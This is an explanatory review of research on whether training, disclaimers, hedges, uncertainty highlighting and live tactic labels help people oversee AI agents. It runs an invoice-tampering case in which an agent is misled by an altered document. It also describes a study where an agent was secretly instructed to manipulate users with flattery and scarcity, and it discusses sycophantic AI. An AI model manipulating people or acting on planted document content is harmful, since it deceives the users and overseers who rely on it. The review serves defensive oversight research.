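This is better evidence for case-specific warnings than for more training, since both groups had the training and only one had the warnings. The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure, but only the lights could show a doctor which recommendations to examine more closely. The method may also work less well outside an experiment, because other models are probably better at catching errors that researchers have inserted than errors that several models would make themselves. In the invoice case, three models that read the same altered invoice could all rate the payment green, because the account number would match the one on the invoice.

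## Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Manipulation-awareness training teaches people about the tactics a message might use on them, whereas the doctors in Pakistan had studied how language models fail. Short lessons make people better at naming a tactic when a researcher asks them to look for one, but have less effect on what people do. In a trial with almost 20,000 hospital employees, training on fake emails cut the share who clicked a bad link by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. None of the trials found from 2025 and 2026 tested professionals who approve an agent's actions, so the evidence for this part of the guidance comes mostly from older fields.

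### A lesson on urgency and expertise

Many of these courses follow inoculation theory, which compares resistance to persuasion with immunity to a disease. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes two parts of inoculation. People are first warned that somebody may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to be on guard. They then see a weakened example of the manipulation, with an explanation. Practice and refreshers are meant to help them remember the lesson.

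A short lesson for the finance department might start by warning that some requests for approval will push the reader to skip a check. It would name two tactics, false urgency and claims of expertise in place of evidence. In a weakened, deliberately silly example, an agent that orders office plants says it has analysed 40,000 ferns and insists that the manager buy a particular one within six minutes. The lesson would explain that the deadline has no source, and that experience with other ferns doesn't show that this one is worth buying. Learners would then sort a dozen messages into manipulative and honest ones, and sort a new set ten days later.

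Half of the practice messages should be honest. For example, an honest message could say that a supplier charges a 2% late fee after Friday and link to the contract clause. If every message were manipulative, a learner could get full marks by distrusting all of them, and might then delay legitimate payments with real deadlines.

The lesson teaches tactics because nobody can list every false claim in advance, while the same few tactics recur. But it can only help with errors that involve a tactic. *How to Outsmart an AI* (Zeller, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from other AI failures, such as calling a poisonous mushroom safe. A trained reader would also have found few tactics in the output of the coding agent that argued honestly for one side.

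Even when there is a tactic, spotting it may not be enough. The finance manager could recognise false urgency and still pay, perhaps because a director is waiting, or could resist the pressure and refuse a genuine payment. Recognising a tactic, resisting it and deciding correctly are therefore separate outcomes, and a good result on one doesn't establish the others.

### Ninety-second videos

Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five animated videos about emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post was randomly assigned to be either manipulative or a neutral version with similar content and length.

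The main score was the gap between a person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. The table gives the effect of each video as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' mean scores, measured in standard deviations.

| Video | Recognising the tactic | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
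| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The effect shrinks from left to right in almost every row, with a simple average of 0.53 for recognition and 0.20 for sharing. If scores follow a normal curve, a random person who saw an inoculation video would outscore a random person who saw the freezer video about 65% of the time on recognition but only about 55% on sharing, where 50% would mean no effect. The sharing score also measured only what people said they would do. None of the scores measured whether people decided correctly, because a manipulative post could be true and a neutral one false.

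The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, and about 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, the researchers showed some of these viewers a single headline and asked which tactic, if any, it used. Across 22,632 answers from viewers and a comparison group, the videos improved recognition by about 5%, just short of the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter. The video on emotional language, the most relevant to the guidance, improved recognition by less than three percentage points and did worse than the one on false choices.

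All the YouTube headlines were manipulative, so the test couldn't show whether viewers would also have called neutral ones manipulative. Someone who had just watched a video about emotional language might pick that answer for any headline. The test was weaker than the laboratory experiments in that respect, although it reached people who hadn't signed up for a study and could skip the video.

A later field test found a much larger effect. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in the UK. Users who saw it were 21 percentage points better at recognising manipulation in a fearmongering headline, and the effect was still there five months later. But this result comes from only 806 quiz answers, and people who answer a quiz in an advertisement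 may be unusually attentive. The question also used a manipulative headline again.

### How long a lesson lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, on how quickly inoculation against misinformation fades. A text that prepared readers for a misleading claim about climate science had an effect size of 0.74 at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. *Bad News*, a game in which players spread invented misinformation to learn how it works, had an effect size of 0.78 at first and 0.24 after nine days, when the effect was no longer statistically significant.

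The results for video are less clear. In the last experiment, a short video on emotional language had an effect of 0.30 at first and 0.23 after 29 days. Yet the paper's discussion says that the effects of videos lost significance within two weeks. Even if the effect did last 29 days, it was modest from the start, so watching the video once would give a manager limited protection.

The content of a refresher seems to matter. About nine days after the first video, some participants saw a second one that explained again how to spot emotional language. At 29 days, the effect in this group was 0.44. Another group saw a video that only repeated the warning about misinformation, and the effect was 0.26, hardly more than with no refresher. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but this is a reason to doubt that reminding staff that manipulation is dangerous will do much by itself.

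Tests can also work as refreshers. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (Lewandowsky and Yesilada, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game was gone after two months, but lasted three months when participants took repeated tests. For a manager who approves payments all year, a few sorting exercises every month would probably be a better use of time than one long course.

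*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI literacy, argues that people need to experience AI failures, not just have them described. This is plausible, but the inoculation results give it mixed support. Viewers of the YouTube videos only had to watch, and in Maertens and colleagues' experiments the effect of the game faded faster than that of the text. However, the text dealt with a single claim, which may have made it easier to remember than the game's six tactics.

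### Better judgment or more suspicion

A lesson can appear to improve judgment when it has only made people more suspicious. Researchers have debated this mainly in relation to the game *Bad News*. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) tested the game with true and false Indian headlines and used ROC analysis to separate judgment from suspicion. This method compares how often people correctly call a headline false with how often they wrongly do so, at every level of strictness. The paper concludes that the game often makes people more reluctant to believe headlines in general but doesn't usually help them tell true from false.

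The choice of test items can make general distrust look like skill at spotting falsehoods. Suppose people rate how believable posts are from 1 to 7, and a game makes them take two points off every rating. A convincing false post falls from 5 to 3, but a true post that already looked doubtful can only fall from 2 to 1, the bottom of the scale. Because the false post loses more points, players seem better at telling the two apart, although they have learned nothing about either. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) warns of a similar effect, and of the opposite one, in which the mix of items hides a change.

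Defenders of inoculation point to an earlier study by Maertens and colleagues, in which players rated true posts as more reliable after the game when the test had equal numbers of true and false ones. General distrust can't explain that result. When most of the posts were false, the gain disappeared. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite meta-analyses from 2024 and 2025 in which inoculation improved discernment. *Re-examining the bad news game* acknowledges two studies that found better discrimination, one of them with feedback exercises added to the game, but calls the effects negligible.

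The evidence for the videos is stronger than the evidence for the game. Roozenbeek and colleagues compared ratings of manipulative posts with ratings of matched neutral ones, and general suspicion would usually have lowered both. But a difference between average ratings can still be misleading near the ends of a scale, as in the example above. It is reasonable to think the videos taught people something about tactics, but an improved score on a misinformation test does not always mean better judgment.

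More suspicion can still help a finance department, as the earlier example of the suspicious reviewer showed. But the department could get the same effect by telling staff to refuse more requests, without paying for a course on tactics.

Answering a question about a manipulation tactic is also different from noticing the tactic unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether inoculation helps people scrolling through a social media feed without being told to look for manipulation. They describe its effectiveness as "limited" in their title. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) had a better result in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*. In a simulated feed with 2,430 people in the UK, inoculation reduced engagement with false posts by more than "false" tags did. An approver's situation resembles that of the people in Wang and colleagues'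 study, because approval screens prompt a decision about whether to pay, not a check for false choices in the message.

### Phishing training at a hospital system

Companies have long trained staff against phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get a password or install software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, including doctors, nurses and finance staff. The employees received one fake phishing email a month at their work address and failed the test if they clicked its link.

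UC San Diego Health randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails. Employees in the control group who clicked a link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page. Its advice was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and it came either as plain text or as questions to answer. Unlike many studies of training, the trial measured behaviour at work and had a comparison group.

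Across the ten emails, the trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, a statistically significant relative improvement of about 9.5%. The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

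Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds. People who had just clicked a link probably wanted to get back to work. Tiredness with repeated training doesn't seem to be the reason, because the completion rate was 23% for first sessions and 24% for later ones.

Another reason the average effect was small is that only employees who clicked saw a training page. The share who had clicked at least once rose steadily from about 10% in the first month to 56% in the last, so in an average later month perhaps 30% of a training group had already seen the material. If the whole effect came from them, it was about 5 or 6 points per trained person (1.7 / 0.3). This rough estimate suggests that the lesson works better than the average implies, but the average is more relevant to an employer paying for the whole programme.

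Employees who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than others in the interactive groups. Those who completed several plain-text sessions did worse with each additional one. Neither result shows that the training caused the difference, because employees chose whether to finish it and got several sessions only by failing repeatedly. Ho and colleagues think the interactive version may have taught something, since completing one plain-text session had no similar benefit.

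Mandatory courses might not solve the problem either. All employees also had to complete annual security training, much of it about deception. Those who had completed it within the past month failed about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier. Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which people who received training did no better than people who were emailed a warning about consequences for future failures. Much of the benefit of training may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

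The trial measured resistance to bad emails but not whether trained employees also ignored genuine ones, so it can't show whether they made better decisions overall.

### Phishing emails and an agent's messages

Phishing and agent approvals have enough in common for this trial to be informative. In both cases, a busy person has to respond quickly to a message, the bad messages are a small share of the total, and security competes with the person's main job. An attacker who has tampered with an invoice may use the same false deadline as one who writes a phishing email. An organisation that can't get staff to spend a minute on a phishing lesson will probably struggle to get them to study an agent's persuasive wording.

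A phishing email comes from an outsider, while the agent is a tool that staff have been told to use. An employee can usually delete a strange email without consequence, but a manager who ignores the agent stops the department's payments. Phishing lessons can also teach people to check the sender's address or a link's destination, whereas an agent's recommendation about an altered invoice appears in the right program, in its usual style, with nothing odd about where it came from.

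This suggests that training against agents will be harder, although approval screens may help. They show the manager that a decision is needed, whereas people often click a link without thinking of it as a decision. As an illustration, if the training had the same relative effect on approvals as it had on clicks, the reviewer in the earlier example, who approved 60 of 100 wrong recommendations with neutral wording, would approve about 54.

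### Learning from the AI's own explanations

Some teams may hope to skip a training course, because an agent that explains itself well could train its users as they work. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested a similar idea with fake news. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot, which argued for the right answer using evidence from the web. At the end of each session, they judged new items without help.

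Participants' accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after they talked with the chatbot than before, and those who started with a wrong answer changed it 81% of the time. The researchers had removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so participants had good reason to trust it.

People did not become better at judging items without help. In the fourth week, their accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, and almost all of the fall was on fake items. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.127). Accuracy before any help is the better measure of lasting skill, so there is no firm evidence that lasting skill declined.

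Rani and colleagues recognise that the larger fall may reflect tiredness or temporary reliance on the chatbot. No group did the same task without AI, so the cause of the decline is uncertain. People judged only four new items in each of these tests, and 38 of the original 105 participants dropped out or failed attention checks.

Many participants nevertheless thought they had learned something. The researchers classed 27% of them as initially sceptical but later convinced that the AI was teaching them. In the final session, one said it had taught them to compare several sources, although the chatbot had been doing that for them. An organisation that asked its staff whether the agent's explanations had improved their judgment could get a similarly encouraging answer.

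Good explanations give readers the conclusion before they have practised reaching it. People did better on fake items when working alone if the chatbot had earlier asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), but the researchers tested many conversational strategies and this result was barely statistically significant. Still, it fits the sorting exercise in the plant lesson, where learners must commit to an answer before they see the explanation.

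### Training against manipulation by AI

Few studies have directly tested training against manipulative or flattering AI. These studies are recent, and most test something closer to a warning than a course. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which randomly chosen participants read a general warning before a language model tried to change their views. In one study, another group also learned about the specific motives of the model they would talk to. The researchers then measured whether people's attitudes had changed and, according to the title, the intervention helped.

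This result differs from that of the biased autocomplete experiment Requarth described, where a warning made no difference. People may find it easier to guard against a chatbot that openly argues with them than against suggestions that appear inside their own sentences. The situation of a professional reading an agent's recommendation is probably somewhere between these cases. Because political questions have no agreed right answer, such a study also can't show whether people who resist persuasion decide correctly.

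A manager who recognises that an agent is flattering them may still approve what it recommends. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found, according to its title, that people who saw labels on a flattering AI thought about it differently but were still influenced by it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of live alerts, also measures whether people spot a manipulative message separately from whether they comply with it.

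There is even less evidence on whether teaching helps people make correct decisions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI* cites a study in which, according to its title, a short AI literacy lesson "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". That lesson covered AI in general, not manipulation. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), a preliminary experiment with analytical problems, addresses a mistake that a lesson on tactics could easily miss. People may treat an AI's feedback as independent when it partly reflects what they told it.

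A less conventional lesson is LLMimic, a role-play in which people act out how a language model is trained. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a defence against persuasive AI. The idea is attractive because it helps explain the tactics people see. But none of these trials tested professionals on approving an agent's actions, so it would be unsafe to assume that a lesson that protects people's political opinions also helps them catch altered invoices.

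### A procedure instead of vigilance

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, argues in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that companies are about to repeat a mistake. They told employees to be suspicious of links and attachments that the employees needed for their work, and now they will tell them to be careful with AI. He thinks nobody can stay sceptical all day about a tool that is usually helpful. He doesn't test this view, but the phishing results are consistent with it.

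He also notes that companies tell employees they are responsible for checking AI output but don't help them notice when a trusted tool is influencing them. Awareness training can easily shift responsibility onto employees, though he doesn't say so outright. After a loss, the company can point to a completed course and say that the manager should have known better. The warning sign will look obvious by then, because everyone will know which invoice was false.

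Zeltser would teach employees to contact security, instead of debating with the tool, when an AI tool recommends something outside normal parameters or suggests going around a process. This is the only one of his proposals that is training in the usual sense. The others are confirmation steps that the agent can't bypass, records of what the agent suggested, and exercises that reward people for reporting odd behaviour.

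This is better advice than "be careful", but its trigger is still too vague for the invoice case. The payment looked normal to the manager, who had no reason to contact anyone. A stronger procedure would depend on a fact about the action. If the account number differed from the one on file, the manager would call the supplier on the phone number on file before paying, whatever reason the agent gave. The manager doesn't have to recognise false urgency to follow this rule. It also works when the message is polite and neutral, or when the agent has made a mistake.

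A rule like this is also fairer to employees. Afterwards, the company can ask whether the manager made the call, which has a clear answer, instead of whether they should have sensed manipulation. If managers regularly skip the call, the company can find out whether they have time to make it.

Procedures also have limits, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A rule about bank accounts would not have helped the 40,000 customers whom an agent had defined as inactive. Training in tactics may still help in cases that no rule covers, particularly if people practise on both honest and manipulative messages. It should also tell them whom to contact when they are unsure. One tampered document could reach several approvers through the same agent, so a report from the first person who notices it could protect the rest.

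## Reminding users that the agent may be wrong

The guidance also includes reminding users that an agent can be wrong. The simplest way is a fixed disclaimer under every answer, which in one experiment helped people use advice better on one of two tasks. Notices only on doubtful messages could help more because they show a manager which messages to check, but they require software that can identify those messages. Each of the main experiments lasted a single session, so the results may not hold for a manager who sees the same notice hundreds of times a week.

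### A fixed disclaimer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a fixed disclaimer with two more elaborate measures. They recruited 400 people online and gave each two difficult questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in each of two photographed jars. They answered every question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for each question and chose between them at random.

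A control group saw a recommended answer with an explanation. A second group saw the same text with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. A fourth group read advice that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice conflicted with the participant's first answer.

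| Version of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of the first column to the second, from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04). This corresponds to a rise in *d′* from about 0.3 to 0.7. Most of the problem remained, since people with the disclaimer still followed wrong advice 44% of the time.

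The result could also be partly luck. It comes from two LSAT questions and is one of 36 comparisons with the control group in the paper's results table. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two values of *p* below 0.05.

In the jar task, no version of the advice made people better at telling good advice from bad. The disclaimer made them more cautious about both. They fully adopted bad estimates 21% of the time instead of 32%, and helpful ones 39% instead of 47%, though the drop for helpful estimates was not statistically significant.

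The results may have differed because a second look was more useful on the LSAT questions. The researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, so "verify" could only mean thinking again. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas many of the beans in a photograph are hidden. If this is right, the disclaimer would do little for a manager who only rereads the agent's message about an altered invoice. It would help if it prompted the manager to call the supplier, but the experiment couldn't show whether a disclaimer prompts outside checks.

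The disclaimer added almost no time, although people rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three measures. In the LSAT task, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one, across all groups. But among people in the disclaimer group who switched to GPT-4o's answer, confidence rose less when that answer was wrong.

Bo and colleagues point out that making people answer first itself makes them think. A manager who opens an approval screen normally sees the recommendation before forming a view, so a disclaimer may be less effective there.

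Teams also can't assume that the model will supply a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that medical disclaimers were disappearing from model output. An organisation that wants a standing reminder should put it in the interface, where a change of model won't remove it.

### Highlighted words

Highlighting is meant to show readers which parts of an answer to doubt. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Bo and colleagues highlighted tokens in red if the log probability was below −1 and in pink if it was below −0.5. If these are natural logarithms, the cutoffs are probabilities of about 37% and 61%.

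On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14. By the earlier formula for harm, if an agent is right 90% of the time, highlighting is worthwhile only when a wrongful approval is more than 7 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal ((0.9 × 14) / (0.1 × 18)). For implicit answers, the threshold is 3.8. Many payments would exceed both thresholds, but the thresholds are rough because the falls in acceptance of right advice were not statistically significant.

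Both measures also took people's time. Participants spent significantly longer on highlighted advice than on plain advice. Implicit answers nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time spent on their first estimate. Highlighting also made people feel less confident and rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

A more basic problem is that a token's probability measures how predictable the word was, not whether the statement is true. In the invoice case, the agent copies the attacker's account number from a document, which makes each digit highly predictable, so the false number would probably not be highlighted. A word in a harmless sentence could turn red because several synonyms would have fitted equally well.

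Readers may then treat unmarked text as if somebody had checked it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on different levels of uncertainty display, found that token-level cues made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. People who were instead shown uncertainty about the relationships stated in an answer clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. This is a serious problem in approvals, because a user who relies on the display instead of making the phone call skips the only check that would have exposed the altered invoice.

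The increase in agreement conflicts with the LSAT result, where people with highlighted text followed advice less often. The two experiments used different tasks, and neither result reliably predicts how finance staff would react. Still, neither experiment supports the assumption that highlighting words in colour helps people find the errors.

### Hedged answers

A simpler approach is to have the agent express doubt in words. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

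This advice is based on a 2024 experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. For two of the groups with AI, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's unclear, but…".

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
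|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. But people without AI were the most accurate. They searched the web for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never hedged. When an AI is wrong half the time, almost anything that makes people rely on it less will improve their accuracy, but the same hedges could do harm when an agent is right 95% of the time.

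The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). This suggests that the hedges made people warier of the AI in general rather than directing them to particular errors. People searched the web more often when an answer was hedged (34.1% of the time, versus 23.0%), as a finance department would want.

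Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which fits about 25 judgments per phrase. The differences between similar phrases may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large for that.

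Hedges would therefore be valuable if models used them mainly when they were wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises evidence that they often don't. A 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues found that models favoured helpful, decisive answers over expressing uncertainty. In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. The 2023 figure describes old models, but a team should still measure how often its own agent is wrong with and without a hedge before asking reviewers to rely on its hedges.

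Even a well-calibrated agent might not hedge in the invoice case. It can be right to be certain that it copied the number accurately, but a manager needs it to hedge about whether the invoice is genuine.

### Labels on AI-written text

Another kind of label only identifies the message as written by AI. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which such labels reduced people's trust. The message may still be just as persuasive, though, since labels on flattering AI changed what people thought of it without reducing its influence.

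A label could even make a message more persuasive, because Tomaino's participants argued back less when they believed they were talking to a chatbot. The effect could differ when the reader can check the message against a contract.

For most approvals, the manager already knows that an agent wrote the recommendation, so a label saying so adds nothing. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer is different because it told participants, who all knew the advice came from ChatGPT, to verify it.

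### Live labels on manipulative tactics

An interface that named manipulative tactics during a conversation produced the strongest result for any kind of notice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) recruited 488 people to ask an AI agent for advice on topics such as managing money. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden instruction to steer them towards harmful choices, such as risky financial decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

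Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. For the other half, a notice appeared in the middle of the screen after the agent's third reply. It warned that the agent could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply. After a short tutorial, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled it "emotional", "cognitive" or "social". Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might work and the hidden aim it might serve. Participants could also open a summary at any time to see a count of the tactics used so far.

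Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without labels moved 15.3 points towards the agent's position, and those with labels moved 3.3 points, 78% less. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Trust in the agent's good intentions, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 3.5 with labels and 5.0 without.

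People's behaviour in the conversation changed less than this suggests. About 40% of the messages from people with labels showed no resistance. They challenged the agent's claims about six times as often as its motives, and they asked for sources or proof in only 21 of 1,927 messages. Their intention to act on the advice also fell less than their opinion of the agent's ethics did.

The experiment can't show which part of the interface worked. The comparison group had no warning, so a single sentence about the chatbot's hidden aim might have produced much of the effect. Some participants may also have reported less change because they didn't want to admit being influenced by an agent they now knew was manipulative. A group that saw only the opening notice would help separate these explanations.

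The study also can't show whether labels help people tell harmful agents from honest ones. Every participant talked to a harmful agent, so more distrust always counted as success. Smith and colleagues did not test what happens when labels are wrong or missing. If the interface labeled a real contract deadline as pressure, a manager might delay a legitimate payment. If it failed to label a persuasive tactic, the manager might take the missing label as a sign of safety.

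These errors would be common with current detection methods. The labels in the experiment came from the agent's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them annotated 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11.

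Access to the agent's plan would not solve the problem in the invoice case either. The agent has read a false document and is trying to help, so its plan would contain no tactic and the manager would see no tag. Live labels are better suited to an agent with a harmful instruction of its own, but an attacker who controls the agent has no reason to let it report its plan accurately.

Smith and colleagues also warn that labelling manipulation in the interface may imply that it is safe to keep talking to the agent, a danger they call a "protective honeypot". In a workplace, a reliable sign that an agent is manipulating staff is a reason to take it out of service rather than just show staff its tactics.

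### When a notice stops carrying information

A standing reminder is the same on every message, so it can help only by prompting people to look again at the answer, and only while they notice it. It may have prompted this on the LSAT questions.

Bo and colleagues warn that their disclaimer might not keep working over long use, because people learn to ignore unfounded warnings. This gradual loss of response is called habituation. Their participants saw the disclaimer on only four pieces of advice. Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the agent sent one message every two minutes, the average user would see a disclaimer on every message 600 times a week.

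Bo and colleagues suggest varying where a disclaimer appears in the conversation, or showing it only where errors are particularly likely. Varying its position may delay habituation but gives the reader no new information. If the team knows where its agent tends to fail, showing the disclaimer only there lets the reader know which output is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a label appears on 70% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. Then 70 of the 160 labelled recommendations (44%) would be wrong, compared with 30 of the 840 unlabelled ones (3.6%). The label gives the manager a good reason to spend time on the labelled recommendations, although the 30 unlabelled errors could receive even less attention than before.

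If the agent improves and makes only 10 errors in 1,000, the same label would appear on 7 wrong recommendations and 99 right ones, so about 93% of labels would be false alarms. This share rises because wrong recommendations have become rarer, even though the detector works as well as before. A manager who investigates 15 labelled payments and finds 14 of them in order will probably stop investigating. To keep the label useful, the team would have to reduce false alarms roughly as fast as the agent improves.

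Interruptions have the same difficulty. When Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an early version of their interface, some said repeated warnings could become a burden, and most wanted to continue without further interruptions. The final version therefore forced people to look once and left the rest optional. This is sensible for a half-hour conversation, but a manager in their second year of using the agent would have to rely on small tags and their memory of a tutorial.

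### Approving less and interrupting more

Usage data from Claude Code give some idea of how users' oversight changes over longer periods. By default, the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can choose to have all its actions approved automatically. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of a February 2026 post by Anthropic, reports that new users did this in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

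One reading is that users become less vigilant over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post that attributes its figures to Anthropic's data, gives a rate of 97% for prompts about individual commands. On this reading, people first stop reading the prompts and eventually turn on full auto-approval.

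But a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. In the earlier invented example, where 90% of recommendations were right, a perfect reviewer would approve 90%. The more discriminating reviewer approved 89.5%, and the ordinary reviewer with neutral wording approved 91.5%. Those rates are close, yet the ordinary reviewer let through 20 more errors in every 1,000 recommendations. A rate of 93% could come from careful reviewers with a good agent or careless reviewers with a mediocre one.

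Alternatively, people may be moving from approving each step to monitoring the work. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the company's summary, in which experienced users let the agent run and intervene "only when needed". Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupt more often during complex tasks and when something seems unusual. Users who had stopped paying attention probably wouldn't interrupt more often.

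But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight. New users can refuse a command at the prompt, while users with full auto-approval get no prompt and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even if people stopped the same number of actions. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which would need more correction. And the two groups may differ in other ways, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to use it long enough to become experienced.

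Claude Code also starts with manual approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people switching to the setting they would have preferred from the beginning. That change would not mean they had become less vigilant.

Each reading may fit different people, or the same person at different times of day. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group stopped and how many it missed. The number of interruptions can't show this, because a user may interrupt a good action or notice a bad one too late.

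Monitoring also works better when mistakes can be undone. A programmer who sees an agent make a bad change to a file can usually restore the earlier version, but a finance manager who notices a wrong account number after a transfer may never recover the money. Users have to approve payments, deletions and changes to access rights before the agent acts, even if experience with coding agents has taught them to prefer monitoring.

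### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

The same article requires overseers to be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. A team that hopes to comply by adding a banner may raise awareness, but the banner doesn't help anyone interpret a particular recommendation. Residents in the breast-imaging experiment doubted the AI's wrong estimates and still sometimes followed them, so awareness alone is a low standard for oversight.

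The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that prepares supplier payments probably falls outside the high-risk categories, however much money it handles. The finance department in the invoice case would then have no duty under Article 14, but would have the same practical reasons to follow it.

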